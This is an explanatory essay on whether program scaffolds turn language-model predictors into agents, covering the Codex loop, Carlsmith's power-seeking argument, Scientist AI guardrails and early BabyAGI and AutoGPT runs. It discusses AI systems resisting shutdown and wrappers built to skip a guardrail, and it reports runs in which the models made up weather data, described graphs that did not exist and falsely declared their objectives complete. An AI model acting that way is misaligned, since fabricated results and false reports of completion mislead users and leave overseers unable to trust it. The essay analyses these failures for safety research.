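# Scaffolded language-model agents: can a text predictor be made into an agent from outside?

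## The question and the parts of a scaffolded agent

A scaffolded language-model agent is a language model with a program wrapped around it. The program gives the model a written goal, carries out the action the model writes in reply, shows it the result and requests the next action. This arrangement became famous in 2023 through AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell work on the same principle. But a language model starts out as a system for predicting text, with no evident stake in whether a bug gets fixed. The question is whether a program that repeatedly requests the next step and carries it out can turn a predictor into an agent.

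People who say yes disagree about why. Some credit the loop, and others credit the training that developers give models after the text-prediction stage. Learning to predict text may already have produced most of the agency, since people pursuing goals wrote much of the text that the models learned from.

A predictor, strictly, is a model trained only to continue a sequence as its training data would. Given half a recipe, it produces a plausible second half. Language models come close to this after pretraining, when developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until it is good at guessing the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model is called a base model. Post-training is any later training that changes the weights, whether through worked examples, human ratings or reinforcement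 learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual order. The company first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a document, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A base model is the closest real example of a pure predictor, though some recent ones are not very close. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining their own model in five stages. The second stage included question-and-answer and instruction-following text, and the third added data resembling trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents at work, so the model was trained on agent-like data before any post-training.

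The scaffold is everything outside the weights. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, defines scaffolding as code around a language model that adds to what the model can do, typically excluding anything that alters the model's internals, such as fine-tuning. This boundary makes the question testable, because an experimenter can hold either the model or the scaffold fixed and change the other. Engineers more often call the scaffold a harness. The Leiden University textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the equation "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness".

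The second term can include many components. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) lists tools, management of context and memory, reusable skills, planning and sub-agents, permission rules, and policies for retries, timeouts and stopping. Retry policies call for some caution, because a program that automatically tries again after every failure looks, from outside, just like a persistent agent.

### One run, step by step

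*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes in detail the loop inside Codex, the company's coding agent. When a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, for example, the program first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (a command line, a plan-updating tool, web search), notes on the working directory and on what the sandbox permits, and finally the user's request.

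The program sends this text to the model, which generates a continuation. The continuation is either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, here a command that prints the README. The model only writes the request, in a format that the program recognises, and the program runs the command. The program then adds the request and the command's output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The model may then generate a request to edit the file, in which case the program makes the edit and appends the result. This can continue for hundreds of tool calls. When a reply contains only a message, such as "I added a diagram", and no tool call, the loop stops and control returns to the user.

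Codex keeps its requests stateless, so each call to the model must include the entire history, or a condensed version once the history grows too long for the model to take in. The model does not change between the third step and the thirtieth. If the system is still working on the diagram at the thirtieth, that is because the request is still in the text, in full or condensed, and because the weights respond to such text by continuing the task. People dispute how much each of these two factors contributes.

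The other detail is the stop test, which decides when a run ends. In Codex, the model's own output ends the run. In the loop that Qin and colleagues built for base models, the program checks whether the model has produced a submission marker, reached the maximum number of steps, or kept repeating an action. If the model tries to submit before it has edited any source file, the program rejects the first attempt and adds a hint that it should edit something. Some of the persistence in such a run therefore comes from the program, and the final score doesn't show this.

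### Why the location of the planning matters

One of the main arguments for worrying about advanced AI depends on planning. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes three properties a system must have for the argument to apply. Advanced capability means beating the best humans at some tasks that confer real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents the effects of gaining or keeping power well enough that the system could predict what would happen if it tried to prevent its own shutdown about as well as a person could.

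The argument depends on planning. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans competently towards an objective has a reason to acquire power and to resist anyone who tries to take it away. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not resist being removed.

Writing a plan does not by itself make a system an agentic planner. Carlsmith gives the example of a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, continuing a prompt that announces an excellent business plan. The system is not an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to further some objective of its own. Carlsmith left open whether such a model does something like planning internally as it produces the text.

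So one can reply to the argument by proposing to build the capability without the planning. Carlsmith takes this reply seriously, since translation and protein classification do not seem to call for planning, specialised systems may have little use for it, and people who fear the risk have a motive to avoid it. Carlsmith also thinks there is a poor record of predicting that AI will need some capability because humans use it for the same task. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, have turned the reply into a research programme. They describe three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They propose a "Scientist AI" that has intelligence without the other two.

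The reply is that anyone can add the missing parts. A scaffold supplies affordances almost by definition. If the program has a command line, the system can act. Goal-directedness is harder to supply, but Carlsmith gives an example of how a combination of systems might produce it. In his example, which automates a chief executive's strategic planning, one system predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that score well with the first, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. None of these components needs to be trying to raise earnings, but the combined system still plans because somebody designed it to.

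This dispute is older than modern language models. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued by email with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, about whether a very capable AI would have to be dangerous (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky imagined something like an enormously capable Google Maps, which would predict the outcome of every possible action, score it against the user's wishes, and report the best one. Tallinn answered that such a system was unstable, since someone need only connect it to a trivial "master" program, such as one that repeatedly queries the predictor for which data packets to send over the internet so as to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. He asked whether adding such a main loop was not rather trivial. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky replied, because he was unsure whether a program that can only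 send packets would accomplish as much as a well-funded human. He worried more about a person using the tool to take over the world.

The following year Karnofsky made the case publicly, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on AI risk. In the passage on tools, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a human reader, while the agent executes the action. Karnofsky thought it was good news that the two steps can be separated, since programmers can decline to write the agent version, but a commenter on that page concluded that a tool is fairly easy to turn into an agent. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, agreed that its writing had not clearly addressed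 Karnofsky's point.

Tallinn's master program is a poor model of a modern scaffold, though. In the 2011 design, the predictor answers questions of the form "what would happen if", and the surrounding program holds the goal, lists the actions and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. All of the goal-pursuit is therefore in the surrounding program, where anyone can read it. The program around a language model usually puts the goal in the prompt as a sentence, compares no outcomes, and takes whatever the model writes next as the action. The old argument shows that a loop around a predictor of consequences makes an agent, but not that a loop around a predictor of text does.

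Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a different case against the tool proposal, based partly on economics and partly on intelligence. The economic argument is that if a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole system more than twice as fast, so a competitor will remove the human. The argument about intelligence is that a system that can choose which data to learn from, what to pay attention to and how long to compute will learn better than one that cannot, and it can always act as a tool when action does not help. But the agents in this argument learn to act by reinforcement learning, so their agency is in the weights rather than in a wrapper.

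A more recent page, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. Branwen's essay briefly raises a third idea, that the danger of planning inside a supposed tool looked less theoretical after GPT-3 learned to imitate agents from offline text prediction alone.

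### Three claims, and what would test them

The statement "A loop makes a language model an agent" combines three claims, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

Claim A is that a language model in a loop behaves as a goal-directed system. The claim is about the system as a whole, wherever its behaviour comes from, and it can be true even if the system has no goals of its own. *AI “Agent” Scaffolds*, a topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong, cautions that these systems are called agents although they do not obviously pursue goals of their own. Under Carlsmith's more permissive definition, something can be an agentic planner when it has a task, even if it has no objectives between tasks.

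Success rates are weak evidence on Claim A. A coding agent that leaves a bug in place may have been unable to find it, or it may have found it and then turned to something else. Only the second is a failure of goal-directedness, which is the extent to which a system uses the abilities it has to reach a given goal. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to measure each ability separately first and then check whether the system uses those abilities when the goal requires them. A high score on an easy task is weak evidence for the same reason.

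Claim B is that the loop, and not the model's weights, supplies the goal-directedness. The alignment researcher Seth Herd came close to this claim in 2023 when he said that scaffolds add the missing agency. It can be tested by comparing the same weights in different scaffolds, or different weights in the same scaffold. There are many comparisons of the first kind. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% inside a standardised scaffold and 55.4% inside Anthropic's Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). The gap is large, but it is weak evidence for Claim B, because both scaffolds contain a loop and the model had already been through post-training. Better tools or better handling of context could account for the whole difference without adding any goal-directedness.

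Experiments of the second kind test the question more directly. If the loop produces goal-directedness, then swapping the weights and keeping the program should leave goal-directedness roughly unchanged. A weaker model will fail more often in any case, so these comparisons need the separate measure of ability too. They also need to vary both the scaffold and the model. *Finding the Right Fit* points out that many leaderboards fix one or the other and so never measure how the two interact.

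Claim C is that scaffolding works even for a model never trained to act, so that any good enough predictor can be made into an agent by adding a scaffold. This is the claim that threatens Bengio's proposal, and the reply to Carlsmith generally. Claim C could be true while Claim B is false. A base model might act sensibly in a loop because its weights already encoded, from its training text, how people get things done, in which case the loop would only let the model use that ability.

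AutoGPT cannot test Claim C. In the notes to Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the developer described the program as "driven by GPT-4", and OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4 on human feedback. If AutoGPT had worked well, post-training might have been the reason. Its failures don't test the claim either, since a base model in the same program might have failed differently, or failed because it lacked ability. OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, which suggests that GPT-4's knowledge came mostly from pretraining. But an exam question requires only one answer, so this finding is weak evidence about whether a model would keep at a task for fifty steps.

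The direct test is to run base models in a loop without changing their weights. Qin and colleagues do this without a chat format or a system prompt. Because base models in standard scaffolds often produce malformed or unstable runs, each run opens with a few steps that an instruction-tuned model took on the same task, and the base model continues from there. The researchers checked that these steps do not reveal the solution. The steps do show the base model what an agent's record looks like, and they may point it towards relevant files, so the experiment tests whether a predictor can continue an agent's work once another model has begun it.

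## Theory: what a loop can and cannot get out of a predictor

The case for Claim C starts from why people write. They write bug reports, travel plans and angry emails because they want something, and a model trained on such text will predict the next line of an angry email better if it has inferred what the writer wants. Jacob Andreas made this argument in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues build on it in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) and then identify problems with it.

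Bengio and his co-authors accept most of Claim C in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, although the paper mainly argues for keeping agency out of AI. A model trained only to match human text has no preference among outcomes, so by their definition it is not goal-directed. But if a program puts a goal into the model's input before every action, each output is a sample of what a person with that goal would probably have written at that point. The model may also infer a goal that nobody typed, based on the sort of person who seems to be writing, and continue the text accordingly.

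The best-known version of the idea is *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, published shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to Scott Alexander's summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus was arguing against early writers on AI risk, who expected an agent with a built-in goal, a genie that carries out orders, or an oracle that answers questions. janus thought that GPT-type models were none of these and called them simulators. GPT continues a text according to the regularities of text, just as physics makes events unfold according to physical law, and neither aims at anything. The text may contain a character with goals, such as Darth Vader, but the goals belong to the character. In one of janus's examples, a user asked GPT a question and got a poor answer, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it, because the model was now continuing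 a text with a clever speaker in it.

Alexander argues that the simulator isn't an agent even in the narrow sense of trying to predict well. A person who had to predict the text of an old manuscript might call the librarian at Oxford. GPT never does, although it could probably explain how. The example is somewhat weaker for a scaffolded model, because the program can give the model a way to call. Whether the model uses it depends on whether the people in its training text looked things up in similar situations.

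According to Douglas and colleagues' summary of a 2023 paper on role play by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, the model plays a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far, rather than a single character. This makes it harder to get an expert out of a predictor, since most of the people who fit a given opening are not experts.

### A model with a memory can compute anything

Another argument for the loop concerns what a model can compute. A language model reads a bounded amount of text, and if it always picks the likeliest continuation, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Some computations are impossible for any such machine. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) started from this limitation and asked whether feeding a model's outputs back to it makes new computations possible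 or is merely convenient.

The construction is a small agent loop. An external memory holds named pieces of text, and one slot holds the current prompt. The program fetches that prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to, and sends it to the model. It then stores any assignments it finds in the reply (a name followed by a value) and repeats until the prompt slot contains the word "halt". Schuurmans kept the program to simple pattern matching so that nobody could say the program was doing the computing.

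The next step was to write prompts that make this system behave as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any program that any other computer can run. Schuurmans chose a machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in A if it was 1. Each state became one prompt, which lists the possible results and a condition, and the model only had to write out the result that the condition selects. Google's Flan-U-PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, got all 29 distinct cases right, which completes the proof because no other case can occur.

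So the loop and the memory add something real, since the weights did not change and the model could not have done this without the memory. But the prompts contain all the machine's rules. The model evaluates one if-then statement at a time, which a lookup table with 29 entries could do just as well. If someone ran an agent on this computer, a human programmer would have written the agent's goals and planning into the prompts. The result isn't evidence about base models either, because Flan-U-PaLM had been instruction-tuned, and even so it was brittle. Schuurmans could not get the construction to work with every model or get reliable results from if-then-else statements.

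Schuurmans treats the model as a processor, and programmers often extend the comparison to ordinary scaffolds. The prompt is then the working memory, a database of notes is the disk, tools are the device drivers, and the scaffold's control code is the program. The comparison helps explain how the same model can be used in both a summariser and a coding agent. It fits poorly with Claim C, though, because we don't normally attribute a program's aims to the chip that runs it.

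The analogy between a model and a chip also breaks down on the question of agency. An instruction to a chip has one exact meaning, but a request like "decide what to do next" has many acceptable answers. Schuurmans's prompts leave the model no choice. The program around a typical agent is much simpler, so the choices depend on the model's weights. Universality shows that a complex enough program can make an agent out of almost any reliable component, but not what a simple program can get out of a predictor.

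### When a predictor believes its own guesses

Douglas and colleagues describe two ways in which a thin program gets less than one would hope. Both affect even a perfect predictor.

Pedro Ortega and colleagues had described one of them in 2021 under the name auto-suggestive delusion. Douglas and colleagues explain it with a stock trader who can tell, from private information, whether a stock is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. Suppose a predictor is trained on the trader's records, which leave out the private information and contain "bought, made a profit" and "sold, made a profit" equally often. A predictor that learns these records perfectly gives buying and selling a chance of 1/2 each, and profit a chance of 1.

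If a program now carries out whatever trade the predictor writes, the trades are coin tosses, and half of them lose money. But after each trade the predictor still forecasts a profit with certainty, because it treats its own action as if an informed trader had taken it. In the records, the trader bought only when the stock was about to rise, so the chance of a profit after a purchase was the chance of a rise given that the trader bought, which is 1. The predictor's own purchase carries no information about the stock, so the chance of a profit after it is just the chance of a rise, 1/2.

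Language models do something similar with facts. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that has to name the author of a research paper, is unsure, and writes "Maxwell". On the next step, its input contains a statement that Maxwell is the author. People who made such statements in the training text often knew who the author was, so the model builds on its own guess.

They tested this with a small transformer and a padlock game. The padlock has 15 switches, and a player flips one at a time until they match a secret code. Ten positions of the code are the same in every game and five are random. The players in the training data always know the whole code, so the data contains no failed attempts. The model learns the ten fixed positions but cannot predict the other five. In a smaller version with three unknown positions, it flips the three switches one after another and then predicts with near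 certainty that the lock is open, although it has tried only four of the eight combinations.

Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on records of its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures. The gap between its forecast of success and the true chance, measured as a KL divergence (zero means no gap), fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, while a model that had learned from random play without any experts opened it 0.05% of the time. Retraining made the model much better at estimating its chance of success but hardly better at succeeding, which is about what one should expect, since it did not supply the information the model was missing.

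### The three-card game

The other problem, which Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, can arise without hidden information. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so that is the best play. Opening with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Opening with a diamond and picking a heart later loses.

Suppose the training data come from players who pick at random. They pick three diamonds in 1/8 of games and always win those. They open with a heart in half of all games and win half of those, or 2/8 of all games. Random play therefore wins 3/8 of the time, and one-third of the wins opened with a diamond.

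Suppose we prompt a perfect predictor of this data for a winning run by starting the record with a statement that the game ended in a win. The predictor opens with a diamond 1/3 of the time, because 1/3 of the winning games in the data open that way. After a diamond it always plays two more, because every winner who opened with a diamond did the same. After a heart it wins half its games. Altogether it wins 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of the time, which is better than random play, but playing three diamonds would win every time.

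Opening with a diamond would be right for this agent, since it plays perfectly from there on. But its forecast is based on the random players in the data, most of whom wasted a diamond start. Douglas and colleagues say that such an agent acts as if it expects someone less competent to choose its later moves. It will therefore avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, as most long tasks do.

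A bigger predictor would not help, because one third is the correct answer to the question the predictor learned to answer. More data of the same kind would only make that answer more exact. Different data would help. If one player in ten were an expert who always played three diamonds, the same arithmetic would give a diamond opening 17/35 of the time, or nearly half. If the records also identified the experts, a user could ask for an expert's game and get three diamonds every time. janus's user did roughly this by asking how a super-smart AI would answer. Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may partly explain why language models need such careful prompting.

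Douglas and colleagues propose fixing this by retraining the predictor on its own games. The agent above plays, the predictor trains on those games, the user again asks for a winning run, and the cycle repeats. The 1/3 in the first row below comes from their paper, and the rest follows from their definition of retraining.

| Games in the training data | Opens with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
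| Random players | (1/8) ÷ (3/8) = 1/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 |
| The agent that opens well 1/3 of the time | (1/3) ÷ (2/3) = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4 |
| The agent that opens well 1/2 of the time | (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3 | 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6 |
| The agent that opens well 2/3 of the time | (2/3) ÷ (5/6) = 4/5 | 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10 |

Each round doubles the odds of a diamond opening, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove more generally that in any game with a fixed number of steps and a win or a loss at the end, repeated retraining converges on the best possible play, provided that the original predictor gave every action a nonzero probability in every situation.

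They also tried it on noughts and crosses, using a Decision Transformer, a model trained on records that state the result before the moves, so that a user can enter "win" and have the model produce the moves. It learned from all 255,168 possible games, then played an opponent that moved at random. With a win counting 1 and a draw 1/2, it averaged 0.71 when moving first, 0.82 after one round of training on its own games, and 0.83 after two. The measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the long run, but it makes the experiment better evidence that retraining improves play than that it does so for the stated reason. The model also had under three million parameters and played only noughts and crosses, so it is very different from a coding agent.

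This fix changes the weights, which matters for Claim B. The loop around an unchanged predictor gives a player that wins 2/3 of its games, and winning the rest requires training. Post-training with human feedback also trains a model on its own outputs, as Douglas and colleagues point out, so one of its effects on chat models may be to remove these two failures.

### What real results can repair

An agent loop leaves the model's weights unchanged and shows it what actually happened. None of these experiments does this, but their examples are simple enough to work out what would happen if they did.

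In the trader example, the program places the order and adds the real outcome to the text. If the trade loses money, the false forecast of a profit does no further harm, because the predictor now continues from the loss. This advantage separates an agent loop from a model writing a story about its own success. But the correction comes only after the money is lost, and the next trade is a coin toss again. A predictor trained only on the trader's records also has no basis for continuing from a loss, because no purchase in those records ever led to one. A language model has read about many bad trades and will probably continue more sensibly, but that ability comes from its weights, not from the loop.

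Feedback does more when the program can fetch the missing information before the model answers. In the Maxwell case, a search tool could put the paper's title page into the prompt. But the model would first have to write a search request, and a predictor of ordinary prose will tend to write a name instead, because people who mention an author seldom write out the search. The scaffold's builder can prevent this by putting worked examples of searching into the prompt, or by making the program always search first.

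Feedback can't help within a single card game, because the player can see everything and the mistake comes on the first move. Over several games, it can help or hurt. With the earlier data, in which one player in ten is an expert, suppose the program leaves each finished game in the prompt. If the agent plays three diamonds in its first game, that record is eight times as likely to come from an expert as from a random player, and the chance of a diamond opening in the next game rises from 17/35 to 73/91, about 80%. If it opens with a heart, which is slightly more likely than a diamond opening, the record rules out an expert, and the chance drops to 1/3 and stays there. Showing a predictor its own bad moves therefore also gives it evidence that it is predicting a bad player.

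A scaffold can solve the card game without retraining the predictor if it does more than loop. The program could list all eight runs, use the predictor trained on random play to estimate each one's probability of winning, and play the best. The predictor would assign a probability of 1 to three diamonds, 1/2 to any run opening with a heart, and 0 to the others. It therefore already contained the information needed to win, and prompting it to imitate a winner was a poor way to extract it. The same method fails with the trader, because that predictor forecasts that buying and selling are both certain to make a profit.

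This kind of search puts the planning in the program, as Tallinn's "master" program did in 2011. The computation it needs also grows quickly. With only two options at each step, a task of fifty steps has about 10^15 possible runs. The simple loop avoids this computation by relying on the model to write a good next step, so it has the problems of imitation.

### Scientist AI and the wrapper

The search also shows that much depends on the kind of predictor inside the loop, and Bengio and his co-authors want to replace that predictor. Their Scientist AI, proposed in 2025, has two components. A world model generates causal theories to explain the observed data and weighs them by how plausible they are and how well they fit. An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer and gives the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory between queries. In the long run they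 would train it from scratch rather than adapt a language model, because a model that learns to continue people's sentences may also pick up people's aims.

They themselves point out that a user could write a program that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds the new observations into the next question. As a guardrail, they propose having another instance of the Scientist AI estimate the chance that a question or answer will lead to harm, and withholding the answer if that chance is above a threshold. They add that technical measures alone are not enough, and that the problem also needs laws and international treaties.

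The reply acknowledges its limits, and it depends mostly on its legal half, because a guardrail protects only against users who have to go through it, and anyone who holds the weights can write a wrapper that leaves it out. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the proposal for not thinking through the consequences of success, and the card game suggests one such consequence. Success would produce a good predictor of what actions lead to, which is what Tallinn's master program needed, and a program built around such a predictor doesn't inherit the habits of mediocre players.

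A wrapped predictor has some advantage over an agent trained on outcomes, which produces whatever outputs bring the outcome about and may produce different ones if people try to stop it. An honest predictor gives the same probability however people intend to use it. If someone wraps it, the goal-seeking comes from the wrapper, which others can switch off. A wrapped Scientist AI could still do great harm if its owner wanted it to, but it would be less likely than an outcome-trained agent to surprise its owner.

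The 2026 version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues), takes this view and no longer treats the wrapper mainly as a threat. It puts any agency the system needs into scaffolding code that people can inspect, and the predictor, called the Predictor, checks what the code proposes to do. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same division of labour, with the example of a scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch.

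Two design choices are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. First, the training set records most text as an act of communication, with its source. For example, it records that a Flat Earth website made a claim, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. Learning to explain why people say things should not require learning to talk like them. Second, the training signal may depend on how well the Predictor accounts for a fixed set of data, but never on what happens after anyone uses its answers.

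The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, if asked. For this, Bengio and colleagues use a method they credit to Ortega and colleagues, who had described the stock trader's delusion. The method separates seeing an action from making one happen, which in the trader's case is the difference between a chance of 1 and a chance of 1/2.

The guardrail uses such forecasts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer from the nonprofit where several of the researchers work, gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that number, the program has the Predictor estimate how likely harm is if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. The first estimate is 30%, which is far too high, so the program returns a symbol meaning that it makes no prediction.

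Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one that would cause harm even with the guardrail on. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with any given level of error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because a Predictor would have to make many mistakes in the same direction to get a major harm past the guardrail, such as wrongly passing a hundred messages to each of a hundred users, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. The proof is short given its assumptions, so the bound's usefulness depends almost entirely on the two numbers, and nobody can compute either in practice. The design also hasn't been built yet. For example, the step that sorts text into facts and acts of communication exists only as a list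 of requirements.

The bound covers goals that might arise inside the Predictor. It does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or the safety of agents built on top of one, which Bengio and colleagues defer to future work. They also note that the guardrail checks one release at a time, so a series of releases that each pass could still add up to something harmful. They treat the safety of the whole series as a separate condition, which the people running the system have to check or assume. This gap matters especially for loops, because a coding agent may take hundreds of steps in a single run.

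## The wrapper agents of 2022 and 2023

The first scaffolded agents that large numbers of people tried came out two days apart. On 28 March 2023 Yohei Nakajima, a partner at the small venture capital firm Untapped Capital, shared a "Task-Driven Autonomous Agent" on Twitter. Nakajima soon cut it to 105 lines of code and published it as BabyAGI. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub. ReAct, a 2022 prompting method, already had a language model alternate written reasoning with actions in a loop, but now anyone with an OpenAI account could type in a goal and watch a program work on it.

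In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (*Fortune*, 15 April 2023), Kahn reported that people were posting videos of BabyAGI finding sales leads, and that others had used AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Kahn thought these free programs could threaten Adept AI and Inflection AI, which had raised $415 million and $225 million respectively to build commercial assistants. Nakajima's original BabyAGI only produced text about tasks, and other developers later connected it to tools.

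### BabyAGI, cycle by cycle

Nakajima modeled BabyAGI on a working habit. In Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, Nakajima describes doing the first task on the list in the morning, adding tasks during the day and reordering the rest at night. BabyAGI does the same with a language model, and *babyagi*, the description that accompanies the code, describes this as an infinite loop.

The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, an open-source toolkit for linking prompts together, contains a complete version of BabyAGI. The program runs in cycles. Between calls to the model, it keeps the objective as a string of text, a list of tasks that at first contains only "Make a todo list", and a vector store, which is a database that retrieves stored text by similarity of meaning.

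1. The program takes the first task off the list.
2. In the execution call, it sends the model the objective, the task and the names of up to five earlier tasks. It treats whatever the model writes as the result.
3. It saves the result in the vector store, under the task's name.
4. In the task-creation call, it sends the objective, the task, the result and the list of unfinished tasks, and requests new tasks that don't overlap with the unfinished ones.
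5. In the prioritisation call, it sends the objective and the whole list, and requests the list back in a better order, with the instruction "Do not remove any tasks."

The program always searches its memory store with the objective as the query, and it pastes only the names of the tasks it finds, not their results, into the next execution prompt. If the second task finds a temperature, that temperature will not be in the prompt when the model writes the report.

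LangChain's example run has the objective "Write a weather report for SF today", a limit of three cycles and no tools.

| Cycle | Tasks on the list | Task the program took | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Make a todo list | Four steps, from checking the temperature range to publishing the report |
| 2 | 5 | Gather data on the day's expected temperature range | That it had gathered the data: a low of 55°F and a high of 68°F |
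| 3 | 9 | Check the current weather conditions | 65°F and clear skies, with an expected range of 60°F to 70°F |

The program then reached its limit and stopped without a report. Writing and publishing the report were the last two of the nine tasks when the third cycle began. The model had no way to look up the weather, so it made up every number, and the range it gave in the third cycle contradicts the one in the second. The guide describes BabyAGI as an agent that can "pretend to execute tasks".

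The goal in this system is a string. The program pastes it into all three prompts in every cycle because the model, as in Codex, keeps nothing between calls. The code never compares the results with the goal, so the program would run the same way if a user replaced the weather report with a request for a sonnet. It stops after a fixed number of cycles, and a comment in the code warns that if the user sets no limit, it "will keep on going forever". The program therefore only repeats the cycle and restates the goal, and any pursuit of the goal has to come from the model's replies.

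LangChain's *BabyAGI* page for JavaScript programmers shows a longer run, in which the program has a web search tool and ten cycles to write a short weather report for San Francisco. In the first cycle the program requested a to-do list, and the model returned the weather instead: sunny, 70°F, light winds, low humidity. That was nearly a short report already, but the program had no test for whether the report was finished, so it went on for nine more cycles of forecasts, averages and graphs. In the fifth cycle the model gave the city's average wind speed over the past month as 3.2 metres per second, and in the tenth, given the same task, it answered 2.7. Two other tasks were to create graphs, and the model, which had no drawing tool, replied as if the graphs existed.

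The program itself causes some of this. The task-creation prompt requests new tasks after every result, and the prioritisation prompt forbids removing any, so even a very capable model that followed its instructions would build up a long list. The imaginary graphs are harder to attribute to the program.

### AutoGPT and the "finish" command

AutoGPT leaves more to the model. LangChain's *AutoGPT* rebuilds it with three tools and shows a complete run from 18 April 2023, again for a San Francisco weather report. Each prompt opens with a name and role ("You are Tom, Assistant"), a numbered list of goals, some constraints, and the available commands (search, write a file, read a file, and finish). The model has to reply in a fixed format, giving its thoughts, a plan and some self-criticism, followed by one command and its inputs. The program runs the command, saves the reply and the result to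 memory, and then prompts the model for the next command, with relevant memories added to the prompt.

This run took three replies. The first was a search, which returned a current temperature of 54°F and sunshine. The second wrote the report to a file. It included the 54°F, but also a high of 62°F, a low of 50°F and no chance of rain, none of which appeared in the search result. The self-criticism in that reply was a reminder to make sure the report was accurate. The third reply was the finish command, with the message "I have completed all my objectives."

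Neither BabyAGI nor this agent checks whether the work is done. BabyAGI could not stop at that point, and this agent stopped because the model wrote that the work was complete.

### What users reported

Users had similar trouble on bigger jobs. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, told *Fast Company* that an agent meant to do market research on waterproof shoes had drifted into researching shoelaces. "They get confused," Omar said, explaining that the agents got stuck in loops because they could not tell what they had already done. Belcic, in *What is AutoGPT?*, an explainer for IBM, lists distraction by inessential tasks, invented facts that later steps build on, and runs that end before the task is finished. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper on a rival framework, reports difficulty getting AutoGPT to follow the rules of MiniWoB++, a benchmark of small web tasks. The loops also cost money, since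 OpenAI charged for every call. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told *Fortune* that accidental bills were the most immediate risk, though Etzioni also thought such agents could become hard to control.

These are anecdotes, and nobody counted how many runs went well, but the one about shoelaces is still informative. If Omar's agent worked at all like BabyAGI, every prompt contained the words "waterproof shoes", and that was not enough to keep the model on its goal. A task-creation prompt also contains the latest result, and a result that mentions laces makes a task about laces a more likely continuation.

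### The same loop with four models

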